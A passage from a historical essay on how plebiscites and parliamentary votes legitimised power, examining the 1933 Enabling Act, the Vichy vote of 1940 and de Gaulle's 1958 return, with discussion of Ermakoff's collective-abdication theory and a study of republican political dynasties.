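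They tested the argument on regimes between 1946 and 2008, allowing for wealth, economic growth, the type of regime and other kinds of election. Regimes that had held at least one plebiscite were about 27 percent less likely to fall in any given year, and in a second type of model they lasted about 46 percent longer. The risk of a coup dropped in the first few years after a plebiscite and stayed low for about ten more. Mass protest also became less likely for a few years, but this finding is weaker and was fully statistically significant only in the model with the most controls for other elections.

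These correlations could mislead in two ways. Secure dictators may be more willing to call a vote, so their security could explain both the plebiscite and the long reign. Also, a regime that collapses in its first year has little time to hold a plebiscite, so the group that held one will contain fewer early failures even if plebiscites have no effect on survival. This second problem may be small here, because rulers tend to hold plebiscites early and the two groups survived at about the same rate in their first years. The first is harder to dismiss. Still, the results fit the theory better than the common idea that a dictator who calls a referendum is starting to liberalise.

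*The Rise of Referendums* (2017) found that the number of plebiscites in dictatorships has fallen, which is surprising if they are so safe and useful for dictators. One possible reason is that a defeat, though rare, can end a dictator's rule, as it did Pinochet's.

### What a huge majority proves

Defenders of plebiscitary rulers argue that if more than 99 percent voted yes, most people must have agreed, even allowing for some fear and fraud.

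A plebiscite's result is evidence of consent only to the extent that it would have been less likely without consent. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that most of a country supports its ruler or opposes him. With open voting and an official count, a supportive country would report a huge majority nine times in ten, and a hostile one eight times in ten. A huge majority should then raise the observer's estimate of the probability of real support from 50 percent to only about 53. If the ballot were secret and independently counted, and a hostile country would therefore produce such a result only one time in ten, the same majority should raise the estimate to 90 percent. Nearly all the difference between the two estimates comes from how people voted and who counted the votes.

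A near-unanimous result can be genuine. In August 1905 Norwegians voted on leaving their union with Sweden, two months after their parliament had declared it dissolved. The result was 368,208 to 184, or 99.95 percent in favour. Bonaparte's vote in 1800 produced the same percentage, and it too was on an accomplished fact. But anyone who doubted the Norwegian result had plenty of other evidence to check it against. Norway had an elected parliament, a free press and a secret ballot, and about 85 percent of those eligible took part. Women, who could not vote, collected nearly 250,000 signatures in support.

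The 43 percent that Pinochet won in 1988 is better evidence of support than the 67 percent he claimed in 1980, because Chileans could safely vote against him in 1988. He had a large following, though it was too small to keep him in office.

Even a real majority may not protect a ruler in a crisis. In May 1870 Louis-Napoleon, by then the emperor Napoleon III, won another plebiscite by about 7.4 million votes to 1.6 million. In September the Prussians captured him at Sedan. Two days later republicans took over in Paris, and almost nobody defended the empire.

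## Germany, March 1933: the vote for the Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it. Hitler had been chancellor for less than eight weeks. Bonaparte and Pinochet already had full control of the state when they held their plebiscites, but Hitler still needed votes from deputies outside his coalition, which lacked the two-thirds majority the constitution required for such a change.

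### What the Act transferred

An enabling act is a law by which a parliament transfers its own law-making power to an executive. Germany had passed several before 1933. Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953) starts with August 1914, when the Reichstag willingly let the federal council make economic rules for the duration of the war. The Reichstag passed two more broad acts in late 1923, during the occupation of the Ruhr and the great inflation. Its own law-making then fell from 98 laws in 1930 to five in 1932, when the president issued sixty emergency decrees. A deputy in 1933 could therefore tell himself that the request was nothing very new.

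In the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, the first article let the cabinet enact national laws, including those on the budget and state borrowing. The second let these laws depart from the constitution, provided they did not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the federal states) as institutions, or the president's powers. The fourth ended parliament's say over treaties. The Act was to lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the one then in office.

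On 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, proposed a formula to the cabinet that copied the act of December 1923 almost word for word and let the government take necessary "measures". Five days later the cabinet approved a broader text that covered formal laws, even ones that contradicted the constitution. Schneider regards the protections for the Reichstag, the Reichsrat and the president as concessions that the government needed to get the bill through. But the government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, and Hitler took over the president's powers that August.

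Because the bill altered the constitution, two thirds of all members had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote for it. The election of 5 March had given the Nazis 288 of the 647 seats and their Nationalist partners 52, a majority but well short of two thirds. The Social Democrats had 120 seats and the Communists 81. The Centre Party with 73 seats, its Bavarian sister party with 19, and a few small parties with 14 in total stood between the two sides. The Centre was a Catholic party that had belonged to most of the republic's governments.

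### Seven weeks of preparation

Hitler had demanded an enabling act as early as November 1932, during failed talks about joining a government. On 30 January 1933, the day he became chancellor, his cabinet discussed how to get one. Alfred Hugenberg, the Nationalist leader, thought the Reichstag would pass it once the government had suppressed the Communists. Hitler said it was impossible to ban the six million people who stood behind the Communist Party, and he feared a general strike. He preferred to hold a new election first.

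The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February. The next day the president signed a decree suspending civil liberties. Morsey (1992), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, an edition of the documents, calls this decree the real constitution of the Third Reich, because it created a permanent state of emergency. The government used the decree against the Communists, and police soon had many of their deputies in custody. The government did not formally ban the party, but it kept all 81 Communist deputies from taking their seats. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, it also kept out 26 of the 120 Social Democrats. Morsey writes that some of these had already fled abroad.

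According to the cabinet minutes of 15 March, Frick explained that 432 deputies had to be present if the Communist seats still counted, but only 378 if they did not. Hermann Göring, who would preside over the sitting, was confident of a majority and said they could have a few Social Democrats removed from the room if necessary. The governing parties then changed the rules of procedure so that absent deputies could count as present. This guarded against a boycott, since the Social Democrats and thirteen others could have brought attendance below 432 by staying away. The government did not need the new rule, because 94 Social Democrats came.

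The arrests alone did not create the two-thirds majority, because the 444 votes in favour would still have come to just over two thirds if all 201 Communists and Social Democrats had been there to vote no. But with 107 deputies on the left missing, the Centre could no longer block the bill alone, as it could have in a full chamber. The bill needed 359 votes from the 538 deputies who took part, and would have had 372 without the Centre's 72. To stop it, the Centre would have needed the Bavarians as well, who would probably have followed its lead. The government's measures therefore weakened the Centre, with which it was negotiating, as well as the parties whose deputies it had locked up.

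### What Hitler promised the Centre

On 20 March Hitler told his ministers that he had just met the Centre Party's representatives. He said they had accepted the need for the Act and asked only for a small committee that the government would keep informed about how it used its powers. He was willing to grant this, and said the Centre's support would raise the government's prestige abroad. The foreign minister suggested putting the agreement in writing, but apparently nobody did.

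Heinrich Brüning, a Centre deputy who had been chancellor from 1930 to 1932, recalled in 1947 that he and three colleagues had drafted an amendment restoring civil and political freedom. Ernst Oberfohren, a Nationalist deputy, suggested that his party introduce it, but the party backed out when 22 of its deputies threatened to join the Nazis.

The Centre then asked Hitler for a letter. In Brüning's account, which Schneider summarises, it was to contain his promise to revoke the parts of the decree of 28 February that restricted citizens' freedoms. Hitler and Frick approved a draft orally and said that written confirmation would arrive before the end of the second reading. When it did not, Centre deputies pressed their chairman, the priest Ludwig Kaas, to announce that the party would vote against the bill. Hitler and Frick assured him that the letter had already been delivered to the building,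 but it had not been.

Schneider doubts that these exchanges took place between the readings of the bill, where Brüning placed them. Kaas had publicly announced the Centre's support during the first reading, and Schneider estimates that the second took about three minutes and the third about one. Schneider thinks the talks took place in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech that afternoon. Morsey notes that Brüning's later accounts are partly inconsistent with his memoirs. But the confusion about times doesn't make the letter itself unlikely. Kaas referred in the chamber to preliminary negotiations, and Morsey finds ample evidence in the party's internal discussions that Hitler's promises impressed its deputies.

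If Brüning was right about the letter, Hitler manipulated the Centre by lying about a fact its vote depended on. The promise is less clearly an inducement, because the letter would have restored freedoms that the government had taken away less than a month earlier and that the deputies and their voters were already entitled to.

### The Centre's meetings and the vote

The Centre's deputies met on the morning of 23 March. Brüning told them that the Act was "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". Early in the afternoon the Reichstag assembled in the Kroll Opera House, its temporary home since the fire. The Nazi leadership had sent men of the SS and SA, the party's paramilitary forces, into the building, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Enabling Act*. A crowd of Nazi activists outside chanted, "We want full powers. Otherwise there will be trouble!"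 Hitler spoke for about an hour and claimed that he would use the new powers only in emergencies. The house then adjourned for three hours.

During the break the Centre's deputies met again. Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and the former chancellor Joseph Wirth said they opposed the Act. Eugen Bolz, who had just lost his post as head of Württemberg's state government, also withheld his consent in a trial vote, according to *Das Ergebnis der Abstimmung*, a German teaching text. Kaas argued for a single party position. "No one can take the responsibility of casting an isolated vote," he said, so the vote had to be "depersonalized". His words come from notes by another Centre deputy, Clara Siebert, which Morsey dates to 1945, so they may not be exact.

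The dissenters gave way, and all the Centre deputies present, including Brüning, voted yes. Four days later Friedrich Dessauer wrote to Brüning that voting yes had been one of the hardest decisions of his life.

Back in the chamber, Otto Wels, the chairman of the Social Democrats, gave the only speech against the bill. He said that the government could take its opponents' freedom and their lives but not their honour. The 94 Social Democrats present cast the only votes against the bill. Historians generally give 444 votes in favour, but the next day's *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*, reported 441. The Reichsrat approved the Act the same evening.

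Hitler could already arrest people without trial under the February decree. The vote let him claim constitutional authority as well, which mattered to people who took their duties from the constitution. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich constitutionally too. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that German judges did not challenge the Act, regarded the government as legitimate and continued to see themselves as servants of the state.

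The deputies who had voted for the Act soon lost their seats. The Reichstag last sat with the old parties on 17 May, according to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament. The government banned the Social Democrats in June, and the Centre dissolved itself in July. Reichstags made up of Nazis and their guests renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

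### Three common explanations

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff studied this vote together with the French parliament's transfer of power to Marshal Pétain in 1940. He used the term "collective abdication" for a group's decision to surrender its power and legitimate the surrender. *Non-action in times of catastrophe* (Understanding Society, 2019), a long review of his work, quotes his description of this as "surrender that legitimizes one's surrender". The Centre's deputies went further than a defeated army does when it gives up, because they formally stated that Hitler was entitled to the powers he wanted.

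In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), Ermakoff argues that the usual explanations of such votes are incomplete or misleading. He restates his argument about Germany in *Abdication and political collapse*, a 2018 essay in Politika.

One explanation is that the deputies were coerced, and voted yes because they were afraid or saw no alternative. Ermakoff's best evidence against this is that every Social Democrat who could reach the chamber voted no, even though the Nazi party had treated the Social Democrats worse than it had treated the Centre. If the threat alone explained the votes, the Social Democrats should have given in first. Ermakoff adds that a threat can provoke resistance when people experience it as an intolerable attack, and that its effect depends on how they interpret their situation and what they believe their colleagues think.

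Ermakoff argues that the Social Democrats who were not Jewish still had something to lose. Some of them had considered abstaining to preserve a chance of coming to terms with the new government, and Göring had told the cabinet that they might. But the Centre may well have had more to lose by voting no instead of yes. Hitler wanted its votes and had made it promises. A Catholic deputy could hope that a yes would protect his party's officials and associations, whereas a Social Democrat had much less reason to expect mercy in return for a yes. The comparison shows that danger alone did not determine how people voted, but not that the Centre would have voted yes if it had been safe to refuse.

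Another explanation is that the deputies miscalculated. Oskar Farny, a Centre deputy, wrote after the war that nobody in 1933 could have imagined what kind of liar Germany had fallen into the hands of, but he was filling in a denazification questionnaire and had an obvious motive for saying so. Ermakoff counters with what Centre politicians said before the vote. In February Bolz warned that the Nazis wanted a state that could do anything and in which the individual meant nothing. In early March Kaas told an audience in Cologne that his party would never tolerate one party's monopoly over Germany. A confidential memo for Centre officials recalled the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and mentioned rumours that the Centre would be next. Hitler had testified in court in 1930 that he meant to win power legally, and he made no secret of wanting to replace the republic.

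Ermakoff also argues that it is hard to stay ignorant about a dangerous, public decision, because people have good reason to find out what it involves. He suggests that in many cases deputies formed their mistaken beliefs after voting yes, when they looked for considerations that made the vote seem sensible. This is persuasive about Hitler's general aims, which the Centre's leaders plainly understood, but less so about the letter. A deputy could know that Hitler wanted a dictatorship and still believe that a written promise would slow him down or give the party something to appeal to later.

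The remaining explanation is ideological sympathy. On this view, the Centre was only weakly committed to democracy, and its preference for an ordered, hierarchical society made it easy to find common ground with the Nazis. Ermakoff replies that people who welcome a law do not agonise over it. Brüning's outburst, Dessauer's letter and the open dissent in the afternoon meeting suggest that some deputies disliked what they were doing. Ermakoff's reply seems right for those deputies, but there is less evidence about the members who kept quiet, some of whom may have found the Act easier to accept than Dessauer did.

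### How a divided party came to vote as one

Ermakoff's own explanation starts with the differences among the deputies. A few would have opposed the Act whatever their colleagues did, and a few others were ready to go over to the winning side. Most were in between and did not want to stand out, so their votes depended on how they expected the rest to vote. But their colleagues were in the same position, so each was looking for guidance to a group that had not made up its mind.

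He argues that people in such a group practise alignment, which he defines as "the act of making oneself indistinguishable from others". This can happen in three ways.

In sequential alignment, one person commits himself publicly and others follow. The first commitment persuades those who needed to see only a few others commit, and their commitments persuade people who needed to see more. Ermakoff's example is the night of 4 August 1789, when the French nobility gave up its feudal rights in a few hours. At the start of the sitting, many nobles were indignant at attacks on their privileges, and then they hesitated. When the duc de Châtelet announced he was renouncing his own rights, other nobles immediately rose to do the same. On Ermakoff's reading, the nobles' famous joy came after they had begun to renounce their rights, so it cannot have caused them to do so.

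Members can also align through private exchange, which Ermakoff calls "local knowledge", without anyone first making a public declaration. They talk to the colleagues they trust, learn which way those colleagues are leaning, and infer what the whole group will do.

Members can sometimes reach a common position without talking to each other. In what Ermakoff calls tacit alignment, each member considers how an event they all know about, such as a leader's speech, will affect the others. If he thinks it will move them towards voting yes, he moves that way too. They may all be guessing, but if they all make the same guess, they will act on it and prove it right.

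The Centre's afternoon meeting fits this account well. Without claiming that the Act was good, Kaas told the deputies that none of them could bear the responsibility of voting alone and that a common vote would relieve them of it. Bolz refused in the trial vote, but voted with the majority once he had seen where it stood. The evidence is not conclusive, because party discipline was normal in German politics and a dissenter might follow his party on an ordinary tax bill too. But Kaas appealed to the burden of individual responsibility rather than to party loyalty.

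The theory also helps explain why the Social Democrats aligned with one another in voting against the act. Once it was clear that the party would refuse, a wavering member had the same reason to go along that Bolz had in the Centre. The unanimous votes of the 94 Social Democrats and the 72 Centre deputies therefore conceal differences in how brave or frightened the members of each party were.

### Whether alignment replaces coercion

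*Social Science History* published three comments on the book in 2010, with a reply. The most favourable, Kimeldorf's *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010), found the subject more puzzling because both parliaments had followed open and democratic procedures. That description is too generous to the German parliament, where more than a hundred elected members could not take their seats and paramilitaries watched the rest.

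Ari Adut raised a more serious objection. According to Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), Adut pointed to the possible effects of coercion and widespread fear of retaliation in France in 1940, and warned against playing down opportunism. Ermakoff accepts that explaining decisions requires examining motives, and his later essay leaves room for opportunists, who desert because they expect to benefit. But he resists inferring from a uniform vote that everyone had the same motive.

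Direction, the problem named in the title of John R. Hall's comment *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), is a real difficulty for the theory. If members only want to vote as the others do, they would be equally content with a unanimous yes or a unanimous no, and the theory by itself does not predict which to expect. Ermakoff treats this openness as a fact about such moments, in which a group may resist, abdicate or fall apart, and nobody can be sure beforehand which it will do.

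Several things help explain why the Centre voted yes. According to the full sentence in Siebert's notes, Kaas said that only a united vote could depersonalise the *acceptance* of the Act. So he was asking for unity behind a yes, and his preference as chairman gave the waverers a position to unite around. The threats also pushed deputies towards a yes, since a deputy who wondered what his colleagues would do knew that they had seen the same armed men. Hitler's promises added to the pressure by supplying a respectable reason for giving in.

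Alignment therefore seems to explain how coercion worked on the Centre, rather than offer an alternative to coercion. Adut (2010), in *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment*, describes the theory as covering any group that faces possible persecution and must decide whether to resist, so it assumes danger from the start. Without that danger, Kaas would have had trouble persuading anyone that a single deputy's vote was too heavy to bear, and a party that had spent the election campaign denouncing Nazi rule would probably have voted against the Act. Ermakoff is right that danger alone did not decide the vote, because the Social Democrats faced the same kind of danger and unanimously voted no. A threat too weak to break each deputy separately could still work if it made them afraid of refusing alone and unsure whether anyone would join them. A formal model of voting under threat can show this numerically.

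## The French parliament in 1940 and 1958

On 10 July 1940, seven years after the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain the power to make a new constitution. In June 1958, the parliament of France's Fourth Republic gave the same power to General Charles de Gaulle. In his Politika essay, Ermakoff counts both votes as collective abdications. Yet de Gaulle's provisional government declared the 1940 transfer void in 1944, while the constitution that resulted from the 1958 transfer is still in force.

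### Defeat and an incomplete parliament

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and beat the French army in six weeks. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned on 16 June because his ministers could not agree whether to seek an armistice. President Albert Lebrun replaced him with Pétain, who was 84 and famous for the defence of Verdun in the First World War. Pétain signed an armistice on 22 June that left the Germans in control of the northern half of the country.

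None of this obliged France to change its constitution. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2023), in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, point out that it could have had a caretaker government, as Belgium and the Netherlands did. In their view, Hitler mainly wanted a stable France that would help pay for his war, and a radical change of regime could have interfered with that. The change was largely the project of Pierre Laval, a former prime minister whom Pétain had made his deputy. Laval saw the defeat as a chance to replace the republic with an authoritarian state aligned with Germany and Italy.

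On the night of 4 July, the government summoned parliament to Vichy, a spa town where it had just settled after fleeing Paris. Members were scattered across a country with hardly any working transport, and fewer than 300 had arrived by 8 July. Some had nowhere to sleep and spent the night before the vote in their cars, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *10 juillet 1940, le jour où 10 médecins ont sauvé l'honneur*. The parties had stopped functioning. Members received the draft bill on 9 July, the day before they had to vote on it.

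Of the 907 deputies and senators who had sat in 1939, about 846 still held their seats. Parliament had expelled most of the Communists after the German-Soviet pact. *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020), a teaching text, counts 176 of the remaining members as absent, and the Académie de Clermont-Ferrand counts 177. Some were prisoners of war or still in uniform. Another 27 had sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia* on 21 June, hoping to continue the war from there, and the government kept them from returning in time. One of them was Pierre Mendès France, a deputy who spoke against de Gaulle in 1958.

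### Laval's warnings and assurances

Laval spent the days before the vote meeting members in small groups. He told them openly that France would have to align itself with the totalitarian states, and he mentioned labour camps. He also used a remark by General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, who had said after a parade on 4 July that the country must be rid of the people who had brought it to this point. Members could easily take that as a hint that the army would act if they did not.

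Léon Blum, the Socialist leader who had headed the left-wing Popular Front government of 1936, voted no. *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* quotes his later account, which says that members were swayed by fear of Jacques Doriot's fascist gangs in the street, Weygand's soldiers at Clermont-Ferrand and the Germans at Moulins. All three were close by. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where parliament met, officially to protect it.

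Laval's assurances were more modest than his warnings, and they mattered most to the members who wanted to help Pétain but keep the republic. A group of senators who were war veterans drafted a rival text. It would have suspended the constitution until peace came and let Pétain govern by decree, but required him to prepare a new constitution with parliament's committees and put it to the nation. Pétain told the veterans that he did not object and sent them to Laval. Laval's own bill had left ratification to the assemblies that the new constitution would create, so the new regime would have approved its own constitution. He now agreed that the nation would ratify it instead. He also said that the two chambers would remain until new ones replaced them, though with less to do.

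These concessions removed much of the reason to support the veterans' text, and parliament never voted on it because the majority gave the government's bill priority. Vincent Badie, a Radical deputy, and 26 others proposed a second motion. They were willing to give Pétain every power he needed to govern in the emergency, but they refused to vote for a bill that would end the republic. When Badie tried to read it out, other members stopped him from reaching the rostrum and the house closed the debate. On the other side, 18 members had signed a declaration by the deputy Gaston Bergery that called for a "new authoritarian order".

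Even the organised opposition did not dispute that Pétain should have exceptional powers, only whether he should also write the constitution. A yes-or-no vote on Laval's bill hid that difference, much as Louis-Napoleon's question had in 1851. A member who wanted to give Pétain exceptional powers but not the power to write the constitution had to either grant both or appear to grant neither.

### The vote of 10 July

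On 9 July the two chambers voted separately on whether the constitution needed revising. Only three deputies and one senator voted no. The senator was Pierre de Chambrun, according to an exhibition by the French Sénat. The next day the chambers met together and passed the bill. Its single article gave all powers to the government, under Pétain's authority and signature, to promulgate a new constitution by one or more acts. The constitution had to guarantee the rights of work, family and fatherland, and the nation had to ratify it.

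The official journal, which Lacroix and colleagues used, recorded 569 votes in favour, 80 against and 20 abstentions. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940*, a page by the French government's remembrance service, gives 570 in favour, and some accounts give 17 abstentions. If all 238 missing members of the 1939 parliament, including the Communists, had come and voted no, Laval would still have won by 569 to 318. Their absence may still have mattered, because the men on the *Massilia* included some of the most determined opponents of the armistice, and waverers at Vichy had fewer people to follow.

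Many who voted yes were not enthusiastic about the bill. The same chamber of deputies had supported the Popular Front four years earlier. A 2020 summary of the dynasty study, published on the economics site VoxEU, mentions members in tears and others already taking steps towards what became the resistance. Few can have misunderstood the bill, since the newspaper *Le Matin* was already calling it a revolution on 8 July. But some late arrivals may have missed Laval's franker statements.

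Fear, defeat and a dislike of parliamentary government all inclined members to vote yes. The parties were gone and no chairman like Kaas could bind a whole group, so each member had to guess how his friends would vote. In this respect, Ermakoff's account of alignment fits better here than in Germany.

### Who voted no

Most researchers who study the 1940 vote have tried to explain why so many members gave in, but Lacroix and colleagues looked at why 80 refused. They suspected that members from political families with a democratic tradition would be more likely to refuse.

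The data come from a biographical dictionary that covers all 847 members in a standard format and names relatives who held office. A member counted as belonging to a dynasty if at least one ancestor had held national or local office. The dynasty counted as pro-democratic if its founder had opposed one of France's earlier autocratic regimes or had belonged to a party that clearly supported the republic. Founders who were monarchists, Bonapartists, conservatives or members of no party did not qualify. Under these rules, 66 members came from pro-democratic dynasties and 60 from other dynasties.

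The raw figures for those who took part in the vote were these:

| Background | Voted | Voted no | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-democratic dynasty | 57 | 12 | 21.1% |
| Other dynasty | 51 | 4 | 7.8% |
| No dynasty | 561 | 64 | 11.4% |

The next step was a linear probability model, a regression in which each coefficient is a change in the probability of voting no:

$$\text{No}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{ProDem}_i + \beta_2\,\text{OtherDyn}_i + \Gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

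ProDem equals one for members of pro-democratic dynasties, OtherDyn equals one for members of other dynasties, and both are zero otherwise. X stands for each member's other known characteristics. Without X, the coefficient β₁ is the gap between the first and last rows, 9.6 percentage points. With controls for age, occupation, education, religion, Freemasonry, war service, political orientation and home department, it rises to 15.1 points. It probably rises because members who were on the left or from occupied departments were more likely to vote no, and members of pro-democratic dynasties were less often in either group than members without a dynasty.

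Being on the left had a much larger effect than family. Left-wing members were about 32 percentage points more likely than right-wing ones to vote no, and Freemasons, whom Pétain's supporters were attacking, were about 12 points more likely than others. The records of 397 veterans show hardly any sign that those who had served under Pétain in the First World War were less willing to oppose him.

They illustrate the result with pairs of similar men, such as Paul Giacobbi and François Piétri, both Corsican lawyers from the moderate left who entered politics in the early 1920s. Giacobbi's father had been a republican senator, and two of Piétri's forebears had been senators under Napoleon III. Giacobbi voted no and joined the resistance, while Piétri voted yes and became Pétain's ambassador in Madrid.

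Lacroix and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that members of pro-democratic dynasties might have been protecting their families' political careers, since a famous republican name is worth less without elections. But they were no less likely than others to get posts under Pétain, and they were about 10 points more likely to join the resistance, which was unlikely to protect a career. The second is upbringing, whose influence could be strengthened or weakened by the people around them. The effect of belonging to such a dynasty was smaller among members who spoke often in parliament and larger among those whose dynasty's founder had belonged to a local farmers' or workers' association. Members who were more involved in parliament may have cared more about what their colleagues were doing, while those with strong local ties may have cared more about what people at home would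 think of them.

The evidence that upbringing explains the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Among the results on members' ties inside and outside parliament, the one for local associations is strong, the one for speaking is weak, and those for holding parliamentary office and for experience in local government are not statistically significant on their own. The two kinds of dynasty are also hard to tell apart once the model includes all the controls. The estimate for other dynasties is then 9.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from 15.1, so part of the effect could come from belonging to any political family.

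The numbers are small as well. If the 57 members from pro-democratic dynasties had voted like members without a dynasty, six or seven of them would have voted no instead of twelve. An earlier draft, Lacroix, Meon and Oosterlinck's *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (2019), put the effect at 7.6 to 9.0 points, so the estimate depends somewhat on choices about data and method. The study also cannot rule out that families differed in some way the dictionary did not record. The published article quotes Pierre-Étienne Flandin, from an old republican family, calling France's institutions a sacred legacy to hand on intact, but he became Pétain's foreign minister five months after the vote.

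### How the transfer became void

Pétain acted on the law the next day. His second constitutional act, which the teaching page *Le régime de Vichy* reproduces, gave the head of state full governmental power and let him make laws in his council of ministers. Another act kept the chambers in existence, as Laval had promised, but adjourned them until Pétain summoned them, which he never did. Le Quotidien du Médecin treats "coup" as a doubtful label for the vote itself but a more defensible one for how Pétain used it on 11 July. He later had a constitution drafted but never put it to the nation.

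De Gaulle's supporters in London denied that the vote had been valid. Their legal adviser, René Cassin, argued that parliament could revise the constitution but could not delegate that power, and that an amendment of 1884 forbade any change to the republican form of government. He also argued that members had not been free with the enemy on French soil.

On 9 August 1944, two months after the Allied landings, de Gaulle's provisional government issued an ordinance declaring that the republic had never legally ceased to exist. It declared void all constitutional acts, laws and regulations issued after 16 June 1940, explicitly including the law of 10 July. In practice, many ordinary rules stayed in force until the government specifically annulled them. The 80 who had voted no received a silver medal in 1945. Another ordinance had already barred those who voted yes from office, unless they could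 show that they had redeemed themselves in the resistance.

Coercion alone does not explain why the ordinance used the date 16 June. Parliament had not yet voted on anything by then, and Lebrun appointed Pétain by the normal procedure. De Gaulle held more broadly that a government that gave up the war had no right to speak for France, whatever parliament said. The members' lack of freedom supported this position but was not the only ground for the annulment.

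The 1946 constitution forbade any constitutional revision while foreign troops occupied French territory, in order to prevent a repetition of 1940. This ban did not apply in 1958, because the troops threatening parliament were French.

### Algiers, Corsica and a plan for Paris

By May 1958 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for three and a half years, and its governments rarely lasted more than a few months. On 13 May the National Assembly was about to vote on a new prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin. Many European settlers in Algeria suspected him of wanting to negotiate with the nationalists. A crowd stormed the government building in Algiers. Army officers joined the rioters in a "committee of public safety" under General Jacques Massu, which demanded a different government in Paris. The Assembly voted Pflimlin in that night.

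De Gaulle had been out of office since 1946. On 15 May, after the army commander in Algeria called out his name to a crowd, he announced that he was ready to take on the powers of the republic, and he did not condemn the revolt. On 24 May rebels from Algiers and paratroopers stationed in Corsica seized the island without firing a shot, and the riot police Pflimlin sent gave up without a fight. Meanwhile, officers were preparing Operation Resurrection, in which paratroopers from Algeria and the south-west would land near Paris, join tanks stationed outside the city and occupy the main public buildings.

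On 27 May de Gaulle said he had begun the regular process of forming a government and told the forces to stay disciplined. Pflimlin had not agreed to this, but he resigned within a day. On 28 May General Dulac, an envoy from Algiers, visited de Gaulle at home and explained the plan for Paris. By Dulac's account, de Gaulle asked how many troops it involved and said he would much rather return by regular means, but did not forbid it. The next day President René Coty told parliament that he would resign unless it accepted de Gaulle.

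### "The consent is vitiated"

De Gaulle presented himself to the deputies on 1 June and spoke for only a few minutes, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *1re Séance du Dimanche 1 Juin 1958* (1958). He described a country at risk of breaking up and perhaps of civil war, and an army "scandalised" by the failings of the authorities. He asked for full powers for six months and a mandate to draft a constitution and put it to a referendum, after which parliament would go into recess until its next ordinary session. He left before the deputies debated his requests.

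Mendès France replied that he could not vote under the threat of a military coup. He said the decision was not free and the consent the Assembly was about to give was "vitiated", the term French lawyers use for consent spoiled by fraud or threats. He accepted that some colleagues would vote yes sincerely, but said others would do so only because they feared a civil war, after days of hearing about preparations for it. Censorship kept the public from hearing about any of this.

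The next speaker, Jean Masson, agreed with him about the coercion but voted yes. Masson said the consent was vitiated by threats against individual deputies and the whole Assembly. But he saw no other government that could govern. Pflimlin's government had won its last vote by a large majority and still collapsed, because it could not make anyone obey it. Refusing de Gaulle might mean a war between armed rebels and an unarmed people. When Masson promised to defend the republic if de Gaulle ever threatened it, a Communist called out that he would do so once the danger had passed.

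The events of 1940 came up throughout the 1958 debate. When Georges Bonnet, who had voted for Pétain's powers, explained why he would vote for de Gaulle's, a deputy shouted that Bonnet had said the same thing in 1940. Jacques Isorni, who had defended Pétain at his trial, refused to support de Gaulle out of loyalty to his former client.

The Assembly accepted de Gaulle by 329 votes to 224. Four in ten voted no, compared with one in eight in 1940. Both parliaments faced an army that might act against them, but the deputies of 1958 could also coordinate with one another. The parties still existed, and the Communists voted as a bloc, while the Socialists split almost evenly. Deputies who refused also knew they had public support, because some 200,000 people had marched through Paris on 28 May to defend the republic.

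### What parliament wrote into the law

The Assembly handled the bills quickly, and its committee worked on the full-powers bill overnight. According to the Assemblée nationale's *2e Séance du 2 Juin 1958* (1958), the Communists had fifteen minutes to discuss that bill, the Socialists ten and the smaller groups five each, including interruptions. The law let the government legislate for six months, except on basic civil liberties.

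The Assembly passed the constitutional law of 3 June by about 350 votes to 161. In his speech de Gaulle had offered three principles: that universal suffrage is the source of all power, that the executive and the legislature must be truly separate, and that the government must answer to parliament. The law contained all three. It also required independent courts that could protect the liberties set out in 1789 and 1946, and a constitution that organised France's relations with its overseas peoples, which de Gaulle had promised separately.

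The law also required the government to consult first a committee in which members of parliament held two thirds of the seats, then the Council of State (France's highest administrative court), and then the voters, whereas Pétain had not been required to consult anyone.

### The September referendum

On 28 September 1958, about 79 percent of voters in mainland France approved the constitution, on a turnout of about 85 percent. The ballot was secret and the count was honest. The Communists, Mendès France and François Mitterrand, a former minister, campaigned openly against the constitution, and more than 4.6 million people on the mainland voted no. By the tests that apply to any plebiscite, the result was fairly good evidence that most people there accepted the constitution.

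The 1958 referendum result was weaker evidence that voters would have chosen the new constitution freely. State radio and television favoured a yes, and nobody knew what the army would do after a no, so many people may have voted for de Gaulle as the best protection against his own supporters. In Algeria the army organised the vote, so the official result of about 96 percent in favour proves very little. Voters in the African colonies could vote no, but de Gaulle had told them that this meant independence without French help. Only Guinea voted no. It became independent within days, and France withdrew its officials and aid.

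### Was it a coup?

Mitterrand told the Assembly on 1 June that de Gaulle's companions had once been honour and the fatherland and were now the coup and sedition, though he had doubtless not chosen them. He said that the general staff had moved officers into useful posts before the riot, including the commander of a paratroop regiment that left the Tunisian frontier for Algiers two days beforehand. He also warned that violent minorities would now know that they could attack democracy and win. In 1964 he published a book against de Gaulle's rule, *Le Coup d'État permanent*.

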